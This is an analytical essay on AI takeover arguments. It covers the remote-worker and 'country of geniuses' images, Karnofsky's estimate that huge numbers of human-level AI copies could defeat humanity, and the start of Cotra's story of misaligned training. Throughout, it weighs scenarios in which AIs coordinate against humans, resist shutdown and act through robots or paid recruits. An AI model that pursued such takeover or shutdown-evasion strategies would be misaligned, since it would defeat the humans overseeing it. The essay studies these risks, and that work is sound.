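*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill, who observed that "many of the most prominent people are no longer pushing the Bostrom arguments". It would be worrying if researchers had kept their conclusion about AI risk but replaced their reasons for it, and people who followed the debate disagreed about whether they had.

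Some writers took the new arguments as a sign that the old ones had failed. They reasoned that later writers refine a sound argument rather than replace it. For example, Bostrom worried that developers would give an AI the wrong goal, and later researchers refined this by adding that training might produce a goal different from the one it rewards. Christiano's gradual scenarios are harder to fit into Bostrom's model, in which a single project gains control of the world. On this view, the old arguments had failed even if the new ones came from new people, since newcomers who found the old arguments convincing would have repeated them.

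Their opponents replied that finding a new problem doesn't solve an old one. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence do not assume that one project wins. The opponents also read Bostrom as predicting very fast progress once AI can do everything humans can, which doesn't require a jump before that point. As the field grew, researchers specialised in problems they could make progress on. They might leave a problem alone because it is hard to study, not because they think it isn't real.

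The first side answered that Bostrom used these premises to show that people must solve the problem in advance because they get no second chance. That conclusion, they said, does need one project to gain control. In his book, Bostrom compares humanity to children playing with a bomb. If progress is gradual, the children instead get a series of firecrackers, each more powerful than the last, and have time to learn from them.

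Both sides have a point, because they are defending different parts of the argument. Without a sudden jump, the premises about goals can still hold, but the claim that there is only one chance loses much of its support. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* similarly concludes that confidence in a discontinuity is what fell. Christiano's position still allows that an already superhuman AI could improve itself explosively if someone introduced it into a world with no other AI, but he expects other AI to exist by the time such a system arrives.

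The older argument may never have been meant to be the only argument for AI risk. A commenter replying to the post *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"* calls the case "highly disjunctive", meaning that any one of several arguments would be enough. The commenter says that people had overemphasized runaway self-improvement, and that some outsiders dismissed the field because they thought it was the only argument. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, also presents separate arguments. The first is about highly competent AI agents with incompatible goals, and its premises don't include a sudden jump. But a long list gives the case less support if several of its arguments share a premise. For example, every argument that depends on misalignment fails if developers turn out to be good at preventing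 it.

There is little evidence about what changed people's minds. In a 2020 question session, Garfinkel was confident that average views had moved away from sudden progress over the previous three years, but he didn't think new evidence could fully explain the change. Many of the arguments for gradual progress could have appeared a decade earlier, and some did. Modern machine learning, another source of optimism, had already largely overtaken older methods when *Superintelligence* came out. Garfinkel concluded that the community had made a mistake at some stage, either in accepting the old arguments or in abandoning them, and said he was "still confused" about how.

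A participant in the same discussion remembered things differently, having heard staff at key organisations say as early as 2017 that something else had replaced the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model". This person thought that few individuals had changed their minds, and that younger people with a background in machine learning had instead joined and tended to agree with Christiano. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers given as an example, objected that neither he nor Christiano had started out in machine learning. He suspected that they had chosen it because they disagreed with the approach of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI.

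An issue of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, reports interviews with four researchers, including the newsletter's own author, who were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments and thought discontinuities fairly unlikely. But the issue is about researchers who expected AI safety to work out "by default", so they are a poor guide to the field as a whole. It is unclear how many people had ever *expected* a discontinuity. One reader of Adamczewski had the impression that many who worked on the problem thought one less likely than not, but prepared for it because the consequences would be so bad.

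Karnofsky's own change of mind is better documented. He had been a critic of the case for AI risk, but he became more worried and made the risk a major priority for Open Philanthropy the same year he defined transformative AI.

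## The remote worker and the "country of geniuses"

Most of the early writing on transformative AI was for researchers and funders. From 2024, the argument reached a much wider public through two images. The "drop-in remote worker" is an AI that a company could hire for any job done at a computer. The "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is millions of copies of an AI more capable than a Nobel laureate. The country of geniuses is much closer to superintelligence than the remote worker is, though neither image uses that word.

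### The drop-in remote worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He discussed it with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that September, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's seminar notice, *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024).

The first essay, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, describes the worker by what it would do in an ordinary job. It would join a company, read the shared documents, message colleagues, attend video calls and use the same software as everyone else. Given a big project, it would work independently for weeks and deliver the finished work.

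Aschenbrenner thought that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, already had the raw ability to do a fair share of many people's jobs. He compared it to a clever recruit who had arrived five minutes earlier and knew nothing about the company. A model that could take in a lot of company material at once might overcome this lack of knowledge. It would also have to use a computer as a person does and keep working on one problem for much longer.

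He put rough numbers on the last of these. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute (a token is a word or part of a word), a 40-hour week comes to 240,000 tokens. GPT-4 could sustain a useful line of thought for a few hundred tokens, equivalent to a few minutes of human thinking. A model that could use millions would do the equivalent of several months' work on a single problem.

Aschenbrenner calls the removal of such limits "unhobbling", and he suspected that the underlying model might not need to be much better than GPT-4. He therefore judges whether an AI counts as a remote worker by how easily a company can take it on. A very intelligent model might still fail this test, because a company would have to rebuild its procedures around the model's gaps. Davidson's scale also requires AI to be easy to adopt, but it allows organisations a year to adjust, whereas the remote worker should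 need hardly any adjustment.

Aschenbrenner therefore predicts that companies may take so long to reorganise around weaker models that the remote worker arrives before they finish. Suppose a law firm begins a three-year project to fit a mediocre system into its work, and in the second year it can hire an AI that needs no fitting. The firm goes from almost no benefit to a very large one, even though capability has risen steadily. Writers who no longer expect a sudden jump in capability can therefore still expect a sudden jump in its effects.

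The step from the remote worker to something more dangerous depends on one job, AI research. AI researchers read papers, think of questions, run experiments on computers, interpret the results and start again. They can do all of this remotely, so an AI that can do any remote job can do theirs. The second essay, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, describes perhaps 100 million automated researchers producing superintelligence, possibly within a year.

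The word "any" matters because an AI could be good enough for most office jobs and still be a poor researcher. In the second essay, Aschenbrenner expects workers "as intelligent as the smartest humans" and tells readers to picture copies of Alec Radford, one of OpenAI's most accomplished researchers, rather than interns. This is a much higher standard than the earlier one of a recruit who needs a month to settle in.

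The worst outcomes also come only after AI has advanced beyond the remote worker. Aschenbrenner lists an overwhelming military advantage and the ability to overthrow the US government among the powers of superintelligence. He compares this to Hernán Cortés conquering the Aztec empire of several million people with about 500 Spaniards. Situational Awareness does not argue that remote workers of human ability could do anything similar. So the remote worker replaces superintelligence as the forecast of what will arrive first, but the danger still comes from superintelligence.

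### The country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, introduced the country in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), an essay about how well things might go. He dislikes the term AGI, which he finds imprecise and full of "sci-fi baggage", and writes about "powerful AI" instead. He has in mind a model with these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so it can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
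- It can use everything a person working remotely can use, including video, a keyboard and the internet, with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification as a smart employee would.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
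- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

The second and third properties describe a very good remote worker. The others add exceptional ability, speed and numbers. Unlike most of the milestones that risk writers adopted after 2016, powerful AI isn't defined by its effect on the world. Amodei's first property concerns what he calls "pure intelligence", the kind of measure that the concept of transformative AI was meant to avoid.

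Amodei expects several limits to slow the country of geniuses down. Cells in a dish grow at a fixed speed, and particle physicists can't choose between theories without data from a bigger accelerator. Some systems are too chaotic to predict much further ahead than we can now. Laws and human habits also slow change. He thinks the AIs will eventually find ways around many of these limits, but not around the laws of physics.

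Most of the limits would slow an attack on humanity as well as a cure for cancer, but the human ones might not. Amodei says that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get its work done, but a misaligned one might be willing to. His reasons for expecting benefits to take years therefore only partly apply to a takeover.

In January 2026 he used the "country of geniuses" again in *The Adolescence of Technology*, this time to describe the risks. He asks readers to imagine that it appears somewhere in the world in about 2027, with a population of 50 million, all of them much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. The reader takes the role of a major state's national security adviser, who has to decide what to worry about.

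Amodei has strengthened his description of the country since 2024. It then consisted of "millions" of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. It now has 50 million members, all *much more capable* than any laureate. The speed he gives varies. He repeats the range of 10 to 100 times human speed in his definition. In the adviser's scenario, he mentions AI operating hundreds of times faster than people, then says the country can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours.

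He derives five risks from the scenario:

1. The country might be hostile and able to dominate the world through weapons, hacking, influence or manufacturing.
2. If it follows instructions, terrorists or other destructive people might use some of its inhabitants.
3. A dictator or a company that controls it might use it to seize power.
4. It might trade peacefully and still cause mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of wealth.
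5. The technology it produces might change the world fast enough to destabilise it.

Only the hostile country is a case of AI takeover. Terrorists and dictators need AI that does what they ask, so their plans would work better if developers had solved misalignment. The fourth and fifth risks don't require anyone to intend harm.

On the first risk, Amodei thinks the country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He answers the objection that the geniuses have no bodies by saying they could take over existing robots, design better ones, or persuade and pay people to act for them.

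Amodei disagrees with Bostrom here. He rejects the claim that training will inevitably make AI seek power, because he thinks it assumes a system that pursues one narrow goal with perfect consistency. Anthropic's researchers have found that models are psychologically messier and pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text. Amodei argues that training produces many strange behaviours, some of which will be both persistent and destructive. For example, a model might decide that it is in a video game and that the way to win is to defeat all the other players. He considers misalignment a real risk but doesn't think theory shows it to be inevitable or even probable, and he thinks humanity's odds are good if people act carefully.

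This claim about motives is more cautious than Bostrom's. It also makes the argument depend more on the claim about ability, because a strange motive matters to humanity as a whole only if the system can act on it successfully. Amodei supports the claim about ability with the size, speed and talent he stipulates for the country.

He nevertheless expects smaller economic effects than some forecasters do. He suggests that growth of 10–20% a year may be possible, whereas Cotra's original definition of transformative AI required 20–30%. At that rate, the country might not count as transformative AI, even though Amodei imagines an adviser calling it the most serious national security threat in a century.

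### How close each comes to superintelligence

Journalists picked up the phrase quickly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explained it as machines with Nobel-level genius in fields such as chemistry and engineering, and Fortune (2026) opened with the warning about national security. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not be ‘Mature’ Enough for Advanced AI* said the essay was about the dangers of developing "a superintelligence". That isn't the term Amodei defines, but the wording is somewhat understandable because he also writes in the essay about everyone having a "superintelligent genius in their pocket".

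A single remote worker fits none of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. It needn't think faster than a person, it is one mind rather than a large group, and it does jobs that people already do. It may still surpass people at some skills, though. Aschenbrenner expects AI to improve unevenly, so that by the time it reaches human level at its weakest skill, it will be far better than people at skills that are easier to train, such as coding.

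The result also depends on the number of workers. One remote worker clearly falls short, but a million of them, all copies of one good engineer, would count as Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence.

The country fits the collective form well, because its tens of millions of brilliant members can divide up a problem and work on it together. It fits the speed form less well. At Bostrom's rate of ten thousand times human speed, a mind could do years of thinking in four hours. At 100 times, it could do about 17 days of thinking, and at ten times only 40 hours. That is still a large advantage in a crisis, when a government might need a day to call a meeting and agree on what to do.

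A quality superintelligence can do things that humans could not manage at any speed. Amodei's definition doesn't require this, because people also prove theorems and write good novels. But his argument sometimes seems to need it. When he considers one state's military owning the whole country of geniuses while other states have nothing comparable, he likens the conflict to "a war between humans and mice". Greater numbers and faster thinking wouldn't let mice understand a trap well enough to design a better one. Like Bostrom's comparison with gorillas, this one assumes a difference in the kind of thinking each side can do.

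Aschenbrenner divides the powers of superintelligence in a similar way. In Situational Awareness, superintelligent systems are "quantitatively" superhuman because there are billions of them and they think much faster than people, and "qualitatively" superhuman because they have ideas that people could not follow. Amodei's "country of geniuses" has most of the quantitative advantages on a smaller scale. Aschenbrenner lists these advantages under superintelligence, while Amodei lists them under a term that avoids the word.

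Other people had described such groups as superintelligent long before. *Modest Superintelligences*, a forum discussion, concerns a proposal to bring together many people as able as the mathematician John von Neumann to work towards one goal. The title calls the group a superintelligence, though each member is human.

Some of Amodei's readers do not consider a country of geniuses superintelligent, because they reserve the term for systems far beyond the best humans, with correspondingly greater power to steer events. The disagreement is partly about where to draw a line on a gradual scale. Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026), in a report from Google DeepMind, treat machine intelligence as a continuum from human-level AGI through superintelligence to a theoretical limit. The remote worker belongs near the start of that range and the country some way along it.

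Replacing superintelligence with the "country of geniuses" removes less from the risk argument than it seems to. Someone who starts with 50 million minds, each much more capable than any living expert, has already accepted most of Bostrom's first premise, that AI will be greatly superior to humans. The replacement does remove the need for a sudden jump, since Amodei expects the country to result from a smooth trend.

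### An employee and a foreign power

Each image also suggests things about AI that nobody has argued for. Calling an AI a worker suggests that it has a manager. Human employees take instructions, answer questions about what they have done and can lose their jobs. Most also obey the law even when their manager isn't watching. Readers may assume that an AI remote worker would be just as easy to supervise.

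Aschenbrenner's own description gives reasons to doubt this. He imagines the worker producing millions of words as it thinks, faster than anyone could read them. He also points out that a company would need to train only one worker and could then copy it. Copying saves a lot of effort, but it removes the protection that employers get, usually without thinking about it, from hiring people with different characters. One dishonest accountant among a thousand employees is a limited problem, but if the company uses a thousand copies of one AI, a hidden fault in the original would be copied into every department.

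The country analogy suggests nearly the opposite. Countries have governments, armies and interests, so a security adviser can sensibly ask what one of them wants. That question may not make sense for 50 million copies of an AI working for different customers. Amodei defines them as able to work independently on unrelated tasks. He describes them as for rent when he discusses terrorism and as belonging to a state when he discusses dictatorship. He acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect because the geniuses' motivations could range from complete obedience to goals that people would find alien.

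To act as one country against humans, the copies would need compatible aims and a way to coordinate without their users stopping them. Amodei comes closest to defending the idea that they would act together in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he considers whether many AI systems could keep one another in check, as people do. He replies that humans vary enormously, while AI companies use similar training methods and may build all their systems from a few underlying models. If those methods fail, they may fail everywhere at once. He adds that even a small share of misaligned copies might do great damage if technology favours attackers over defenders.

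This is a good reason to expect many copies to go wrong in the same way, but it doesn't show that they would cooperate. Suppose a flaw in training makes every copy care only about getting a high score on its own task. All of them would be misaligned in the same way, but two copies working for rival companies would still have reason to sabotage each other. The copies would cooperate only if the flaw gave them a common goal, or if they saw more to gain from helping one another than from helping their users.

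Large groups of talented people sometimes work together on one goal. A participant in *Modest Superintelligences* gives the example of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which more than 10,000 scientists and engineers from over 100 countries helped to build. The participant doubts that they were all geniuses, that most of them worked on nothing else, or that they cooperated as well as the imagined group would. Copies of one AI might cooperate better, since they would start with the same knowledge and could share information more easily. But that would be a further advantage over human groups, and the claim that they would have it needs its own evidence.

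The country is also vulnerable because it exists in a data centre that someone else owns. *Dario Amodei’s “Machines of Loving Grace” sound incredibly dangerous, for Humans*, a response to Amodei's hopeful 2024 essay about medicine and democracy, reverses the roles and imagines humans inside a data centre run by less intelligent beings. It says the beings might delete the humans before they could do anything important, or the humans might, with careful planning, take control of the outside world, perhaps through remotely operated robots. It adds that someone with bad intentions could seize the data centre and put its inhabitants to work.

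### Whether the threat is the right size

Some readers of the 2026 essay complained instead that the country is too small. Fifty million geniuses thinking ten times as fast as people would be a frightening opponent, but humanity could conceivably deal with them. Trillions of far more intelligent minds, spread across the solar system and thinking ten thousand times as fast as people, would leave humans with no role. They found it suspicious that the decisive moment should come exactly when the threat is large enough to take seriously and small enough to survive. If AI keeps improving, the country is only a stage, and a plan that works against it might fail soon afterwards.

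Others replied that the numbers are not arbitrary. Amodei's 2024 definition bases the millions of copies on the expected size of computer clusters in about 2027, and their speed on how fast AI systems already read and write. AI would probably reach the size of the country before it reached trillions of minds. If humans can't keep control at that stage, their plans for later stages won't matter, but if they can, they may have 50 million capable allies to help with those stages.

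The reply works best if the country's successors take a reasonable amount of time to arrive. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argued that AI would probably help build better AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people imagine, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns when data and experiments are the bottleneck. By January 2026 he was more worried about speed. He wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation without human help, and that whoever was ahead might then gain a runaway lead. If so, more capable systems could supersede the country soon after it appeared.

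### How late-2026 systems compare

The remote worker looks much less hypothetical than it did in 2024. Models now use computers and reason at length before they answer, two of the things Aschenbrenner found missing from GPT-4. In a footnote to his January essay, Amodei cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person about four hours. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That is a large improvement, though Aschenbrenner's worker was supposed to manage projects lasting weeks.

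Programming is the job where the description fits best. Axios reported in January that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published later in 2026, Amodei wrote that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. But these companies are the best placed to adapt their work to AI, and the remote worker was supposed to suit companies that hadn't adapted at all. Amodei expected in January that some businesses would take years to adopt AI, but an AI they could simply hire should spread faster than that.

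Parts of the "country of geniuses" now exist too. In January, Amodei said only that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. AI has since solved some of the most famous of them, so it meets the mathematical part of his first property. His main example from spring 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities he thinks showed that AI had become a tool of "global and national strategic consequence". Copies of current models can also work together in large teams.

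Amodei did not think this amounted to the full country. In the policy essay he still expected powerful AI to need another year or two of progress at the established rate. His definition requires one model that outperforms the best people in most fields and at every kind of remote work, and success in mathematics and hacking doesn't show that a model can do this. Computers can often check answers in those two fields, which makes them easier to train for than diplomacy or running a company. A country planning to take over the world would need those skills too.

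## Whether human-level AI could overpower humanity by numbers

Every member of Amodei's hypothetical country of AIs is a genius. Karnofsky had argued earlier, in the 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs of ordinary human ability could also defeat humanity if there were enough of them. The essay is the main attempt to show that AI could take over without superintelligence.

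He begins with Bostrom's version of the argument, in which an AI acquires "cognitive superpowers" such as manipulating people at will or inventing weapons that no army can resist. He expects this version to convince many readers but doesn't think the danger depends on such superpowers. His own version assumes AIs with roughly human abilities that come to outnumber people and control more resources. By "defeat" he means that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

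### The 2022 calculation

Training a model takes far more computing than running it. A developer that has just trained a human-level AI therefore has enough computing power to run a great many copies. To estimate how many, Karnofsky supposed that an AI able to do any remote job would arrive in about 2036, and adapted two figures from Cotra's 2020 report:

- Training the AI takes 10^30 operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic.
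- Running one copy at human speed takes 10^14 operations per second.

Dividing the first by the second gives the running time that the same amount of computing would buy:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

A year has about 32 million seconds, so this is about 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies running for a year. Karnofsky compares these copies with the world's working-age population, which he puts at about 5 billion. They would equal about 6% of it. They would also outnumber the staff of Google or Intel by more than a thousand to one, and the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one.

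The comparison understates how much work the copies could do, because they can run all night and at weekends. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40 of them, so 300 million copies running nonstop would work as many hours as almost 1.3 billion full-time workers.

Karnofsky made these assumptions in 2022 about a system that didn't exist. He chose them to fit a fairly early arrival, and says that Cotra's central figures would give more copies at a later date. The number of copies depends on how much computing power it takes to train the AI compared with running one copy. If human-level AI takes less computing power to train, it will be easier to build, but its developer will start with fewer copies.

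### The same calculation with 2026 figures

The largest training runs of 2026 used about a thousandth of the computation Karnofsky assumed. Parekh's *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (2026) cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and *My picture of the present in AI* estimates about the same for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum user quotes Anthropic as saying that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 operations.

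The computation needed to run each AI worker is harder to establish, because nobody knows how much machine thinking equals a day of human work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5, a 2025 model, needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token. It converts tokens into work in two ways. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, five times Aschenbrenner's rate. Alternatively, GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a day's work.

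If a token takes 300 billion operations and a day's work takes a million tokens, then a day's work takes 3 × 10^17 operations. Over an eight-hour day, that is about 10^13 operations per second, a tenth of what Karnofsky assumed.

| | Karnofsky, 2022 | With 2026 training figures |
|---|---|---|
| Operations to train | 10^30 | 10^27 |
| Operations per second to run one copy | 10^14 | about 10^13 |
| Running time for the same computing | 10^16 seconds | 10^14 seconds |
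| Copies for one year | 300 million | 3 million |
| Full-time workers with the same hours | 1.3 billion | 13 million |

The updated number of copies is a hundredth of the original and very uncertain. The extremes of Epoch AI's ranges give from 200,000 to 40 million copies, and the calculation combines the compute used to train a 2026 model with the compute used to run a 2025 model. A larger model would probably need more operations per token, though it might need fewer tokens.

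Both versions also simplify how the machines work. If training took three months, the same machines could run four times as many copies at once, and could keep running them after the three months were up. But chips spend more of their time waiting for data when they run a model than when they train one. *My picture of the present in AI* assumes that training uses 40% of a chip's maximum speed, while Epoch AI assumes 5–30% for running GPT-5.

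Three million extra workers wouldn't put a developer in what Karnofsky calls "the same ballpark" as humanity. But current models can't do every remote job, and a model that can may take much more computing to train. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a training run would reach Karnofsky's 10^30 operations around the beginning of 2031.

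A developer could also use more machines than it trained the model on. The upper limit is all the AI hardware in the world, and here too the estimate takes several steps:

1. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that the 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips available at the end of 2025 could generate about 500 million tokens a second. This assumes that they all run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and that each request includes a very long text, as agents' requests often do.
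2. That comes to 43 trillion tokens a day. At a million tokens for a day's work, the chips could do the work of 43 million people.
3. The chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power, so all of it together could do the work of about 110 million.
4. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, an Epoch AI analysis from November 2026, measured how much the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown. If that pace held throughout 2026, the total at the end of the year would be about 500 million workers. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 3.4-fold growth gives about 370 million.

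The length of the text matters a great deal. With texts a fifth as long, the same chips produce twelve times as many tokens.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, reach a similar answer by another method. They estimate how many AI chips manufacturers can make from 2025 to 2027, given the supply of the fast memory each chip needs, and multiply by the number of agents a chip can run. The hardware could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the best current models. Running without a break, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time workers. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run 1.9 billion agents, matching the hours of 8 billion workers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls nearly 2 billion the upper bound.

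So the world may soon have the hardware for the workforce Karnofsky described, but that hardware belongs to many rival companies and governments. In his scenario, a single developer has hundreds of millions of copies as soon as it finishes training the model. With 2026 figures, a population of that size would have to include AIs trained by different companies and run for different customers. These AIs would be less likely to share a goal than copies of one model, and would find it harder to plan together.

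### From head count to power

The power of a large AI workforce depends on what each copy can do. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 forum post, says that 100 million AGIs would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce if each was as productive as a typical American worker. Current systems don't match that productivity on every task. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million digital workers in 2025 (range 400,000 to 300 million), but warned that they couldn't replace 7 million employees because they couldn't do all of the employees' work. Such gaps matter even more in a takeover, because a plan can fail at a single step that no copy can do, however many copies there are.

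The same hardware can run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. That is as much thinking as 50 million copies could do at human speed. The forecast is about superintelligent AIs, but human-level ones could also be run as fewer, faster copies. Fast copies would have an advantage over people in a crisis that lasted hours, but much less of one while waiting for a factory to be finished.

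Karnofsky next considers money, comparing the copies to unusually well-paid people such as scientists, software engineers and traders who use mathematical models. He thinks that together they could build a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. Li and Bye calculate that the hardware they expect could bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year if paying customers used a fifth of it at current prices. But if leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and Li and Bye say there may be more agents than anyone wants to pay for. Prices are also falling quickly. By default, the money goes to the companies that run the AIs, so a hostile AI population would still have to get control of it.

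Karnofsky expects the AIs' earnings to pay for more hardware, which could "quickly" bring their number to billions. Chip manufacturing limits how quickly this could happen, even if rich AIs outbid other customers for the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months.

The population could also grow if each copy became cheaper to run, and Karnofsky expects AIs to do research on this. The evidence for falling costs is stronger. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even at the 9-fold rate, the money that runs 3 million copies would run 27 million a year later.

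Finally, the AIs would need a way to act on the physical world. Like Amodei, Karnofsky expects them to work through robots and human recruits. He asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to destroy civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about them.

### Factories, managers and off switches

Most of what an economy or an army needs takes more than thought. A company with a brilliant new engine design still has to build prototypes, find suppliers, satisfy regulators and persuade people to buy the engine. Karnofsky replies that AIs would have human helpers and machines, and that companies will probably have put AI in charge of much of their equipment by then. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that software can't affect the physical world, but it doesn't show how quickly 300 million engineers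 could produce anything if they had to share existing factories. The data centres also need electricity and repairs. An AI population that needed people to provide these would not be what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, and it would have a strong reason not to destroy the humans it relied on.

Each extra copy may also add less than the last. Traders, for example, make money partly by spotting mistakes that other traders have missed. The first thousand copies might find most of these mistakes, leaving little for the next million, especially as copies of one model would tend to notice the same things. Davidson's model likewise caps what AI thinking can add to world output when technology and physical capital don't grow. Karnofsky's essay doesn't address this problem. He says the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans are what matter, which treats numbers as a fair measure of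 strength. Still, a hostile population of 300 million copies might not need them all to be useful, since the first ten million could be enough to win.

Another objection is that it would be hard to find work for so many copies. Suppose a manager at a commodity-trading firm gets a million new employees overnight. Someone has to decide what each will work on, who reports to whom, and how to stop them from giving customers contradictory answers. Karnofsky doesn't answer this objection either, but it has become weaker since 2022. Firms have had several years to learn to work with less capable AI, and AIs can manage other AIs. Research may also be easier to divide up than a trading business. Companies wouldn't get much benefit from hundreds of millions of copies until managers solved this problem, so they would have little reason to run that many before then.

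Karnofsky thinks a world in which people deliberately run very few human-level AIs could be even more dangerous, because large amounts of computing power would be available to anyone, or any AI, that wanted to create a large population of them. He describes this with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". In 2026, however, the computing power was already in use. Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce them grew 3.4-fold, and expected a shortage. In a shortage, running a few million unauthorised copies would take machines away from paying customers, which would probably lead to complaints.

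The most obvious objection is that people can switch the servers off. Karnofsky grants that this would make things harder for the AIs, since humans could shut down or attack the few areas that held most of the servers if everyone could see what the AIs were planning. But he replies that a large population of AIs would probably find some way to protect itself from shutdown.

That reply depends on how the AIs' skills compare with those of the people guarding the servers, which the number of copies doesn't determine. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so the US government could order most of it to stop. It is less certain that it would do so in time. Karnofsky compares the situation to a revolution, where there are warning signs but people start fighting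 quite suddenly once they see a chance of winning. A government would also hesitate to act on a warning that might be false if that meant switching off systems that ran its hospitals and banks.

### Intent and joint action

Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity, and leaves why this might happen for later essays. His calculation supports only the claim that human-level AI could supply an enormous amount of labour, probably enough to matter in a conflict if all of it were on one side.

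He thinks this should worry people even before anyone explains why an AI would be hostile, because very few things could end civilisation if they "tried". But some groups of people could too. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers, who run its power grid, its banks and most of its government. If they all decided to bring the country down, they would very likely succeed. People don't worry about this, because the workers have no such goal and no way of agreeing on one. To worry about 300 million AIs, we need some reason to think they would be different, such as a single training flaw that gave them all the same hostile goal.

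The calculation also doesn't remove superintelligence from the argument, because 300 million skilled copies working together would count as what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence. Karnofsky replaces one AI that thinks better than people with a very large number of AIs that think about as well as people do. This makes the claim about ability easier to believe, but hundreds of millions of copies would have to act together in a revolt, a requirement that Bostrom's single system didn't have.

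## Which premises of the older argument still hold for human-level AI

Bostrom's seven premises describe a single superintelligent system. Some also hold for a large population of human-level AIs, while others fail or need another premise to support them. To test them, we can assume that millions of AI copies run at once, that each is about as capable as a skilled professional, and that none ever improves. The last assumption is artificial because such AIs could do AI research, but it lets us see how much of the argument holds without superintelligence.

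### Superiority and suddenness

The first premise, that AI greatly exceeds humans in nearly all domains, is false by assumption. A large group of human-level AIs might still outdo humanity as a whole, but only if its members work well together.

Human-level AI involves no sudden rise to superiority, so that premise fails too. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, separates several things that people mean by a sudden takeoff: fast progress, progress faster than earlier trends predicted, one group getting far ahead of everyone else, AI speeding up AI research in general, and one system repeatedly improving itself. These can occur separately. For example, AI could improve very quickly while staying on trend, with no company far in front. Carlsmith assumes none of them and thinks serious risks can arise without them.

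A jump in the number of AIs is still possible at human level, because a developer could start millions of copies of a model soon after training it. That would shock employers and governments, but it wouldn't make any single copy harder to test or outwit.

### How training could produce the wrong goals

An AI can have a goal without having feelings. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, on Cold Takes, Karnofsky says that an AI "aims" for something if it makes choices and plans that lead to a particular state of the world, as the chess computer Deep Blue did with checkmate. Bostrom's premise is that such aims may conflict with what developers intended, but his orthogonality thesis shows at most that this is possible. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures*, a 2022 essay about an imaginary company called Magma and its model, Alex, explains in more detail how such a conflict could arise.

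Cotra makes three assumptions. The first is that Magma tries to build the most powerful model it can and doesn't stop before the model could defeat humanity. The second is that its training method keeps working as models grow and tasks get harder. The third is that Magma makes a real effort on everyday safety but takes only the most obvious precautions against a takeover. If all three hold, she thinks a takeover is more likely than not. She finds the second plausible. She adopts the other two to see what would happen without special precautions, and doesn't claim they are true.

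She calls the training method "human feedback on diverse tasks". In her story, it leads to trouble in these steps:

1. Alex learns to predict what comes next in text, video and other data, and then to imitate what people do at a computer.
2. Magma gives Alex a wide range of tasks, such as solving maths puzzles, writing software and advising on business decisions. People judge much of the work, and Magma adjusts Alex so that it produces more of whatever scored well.
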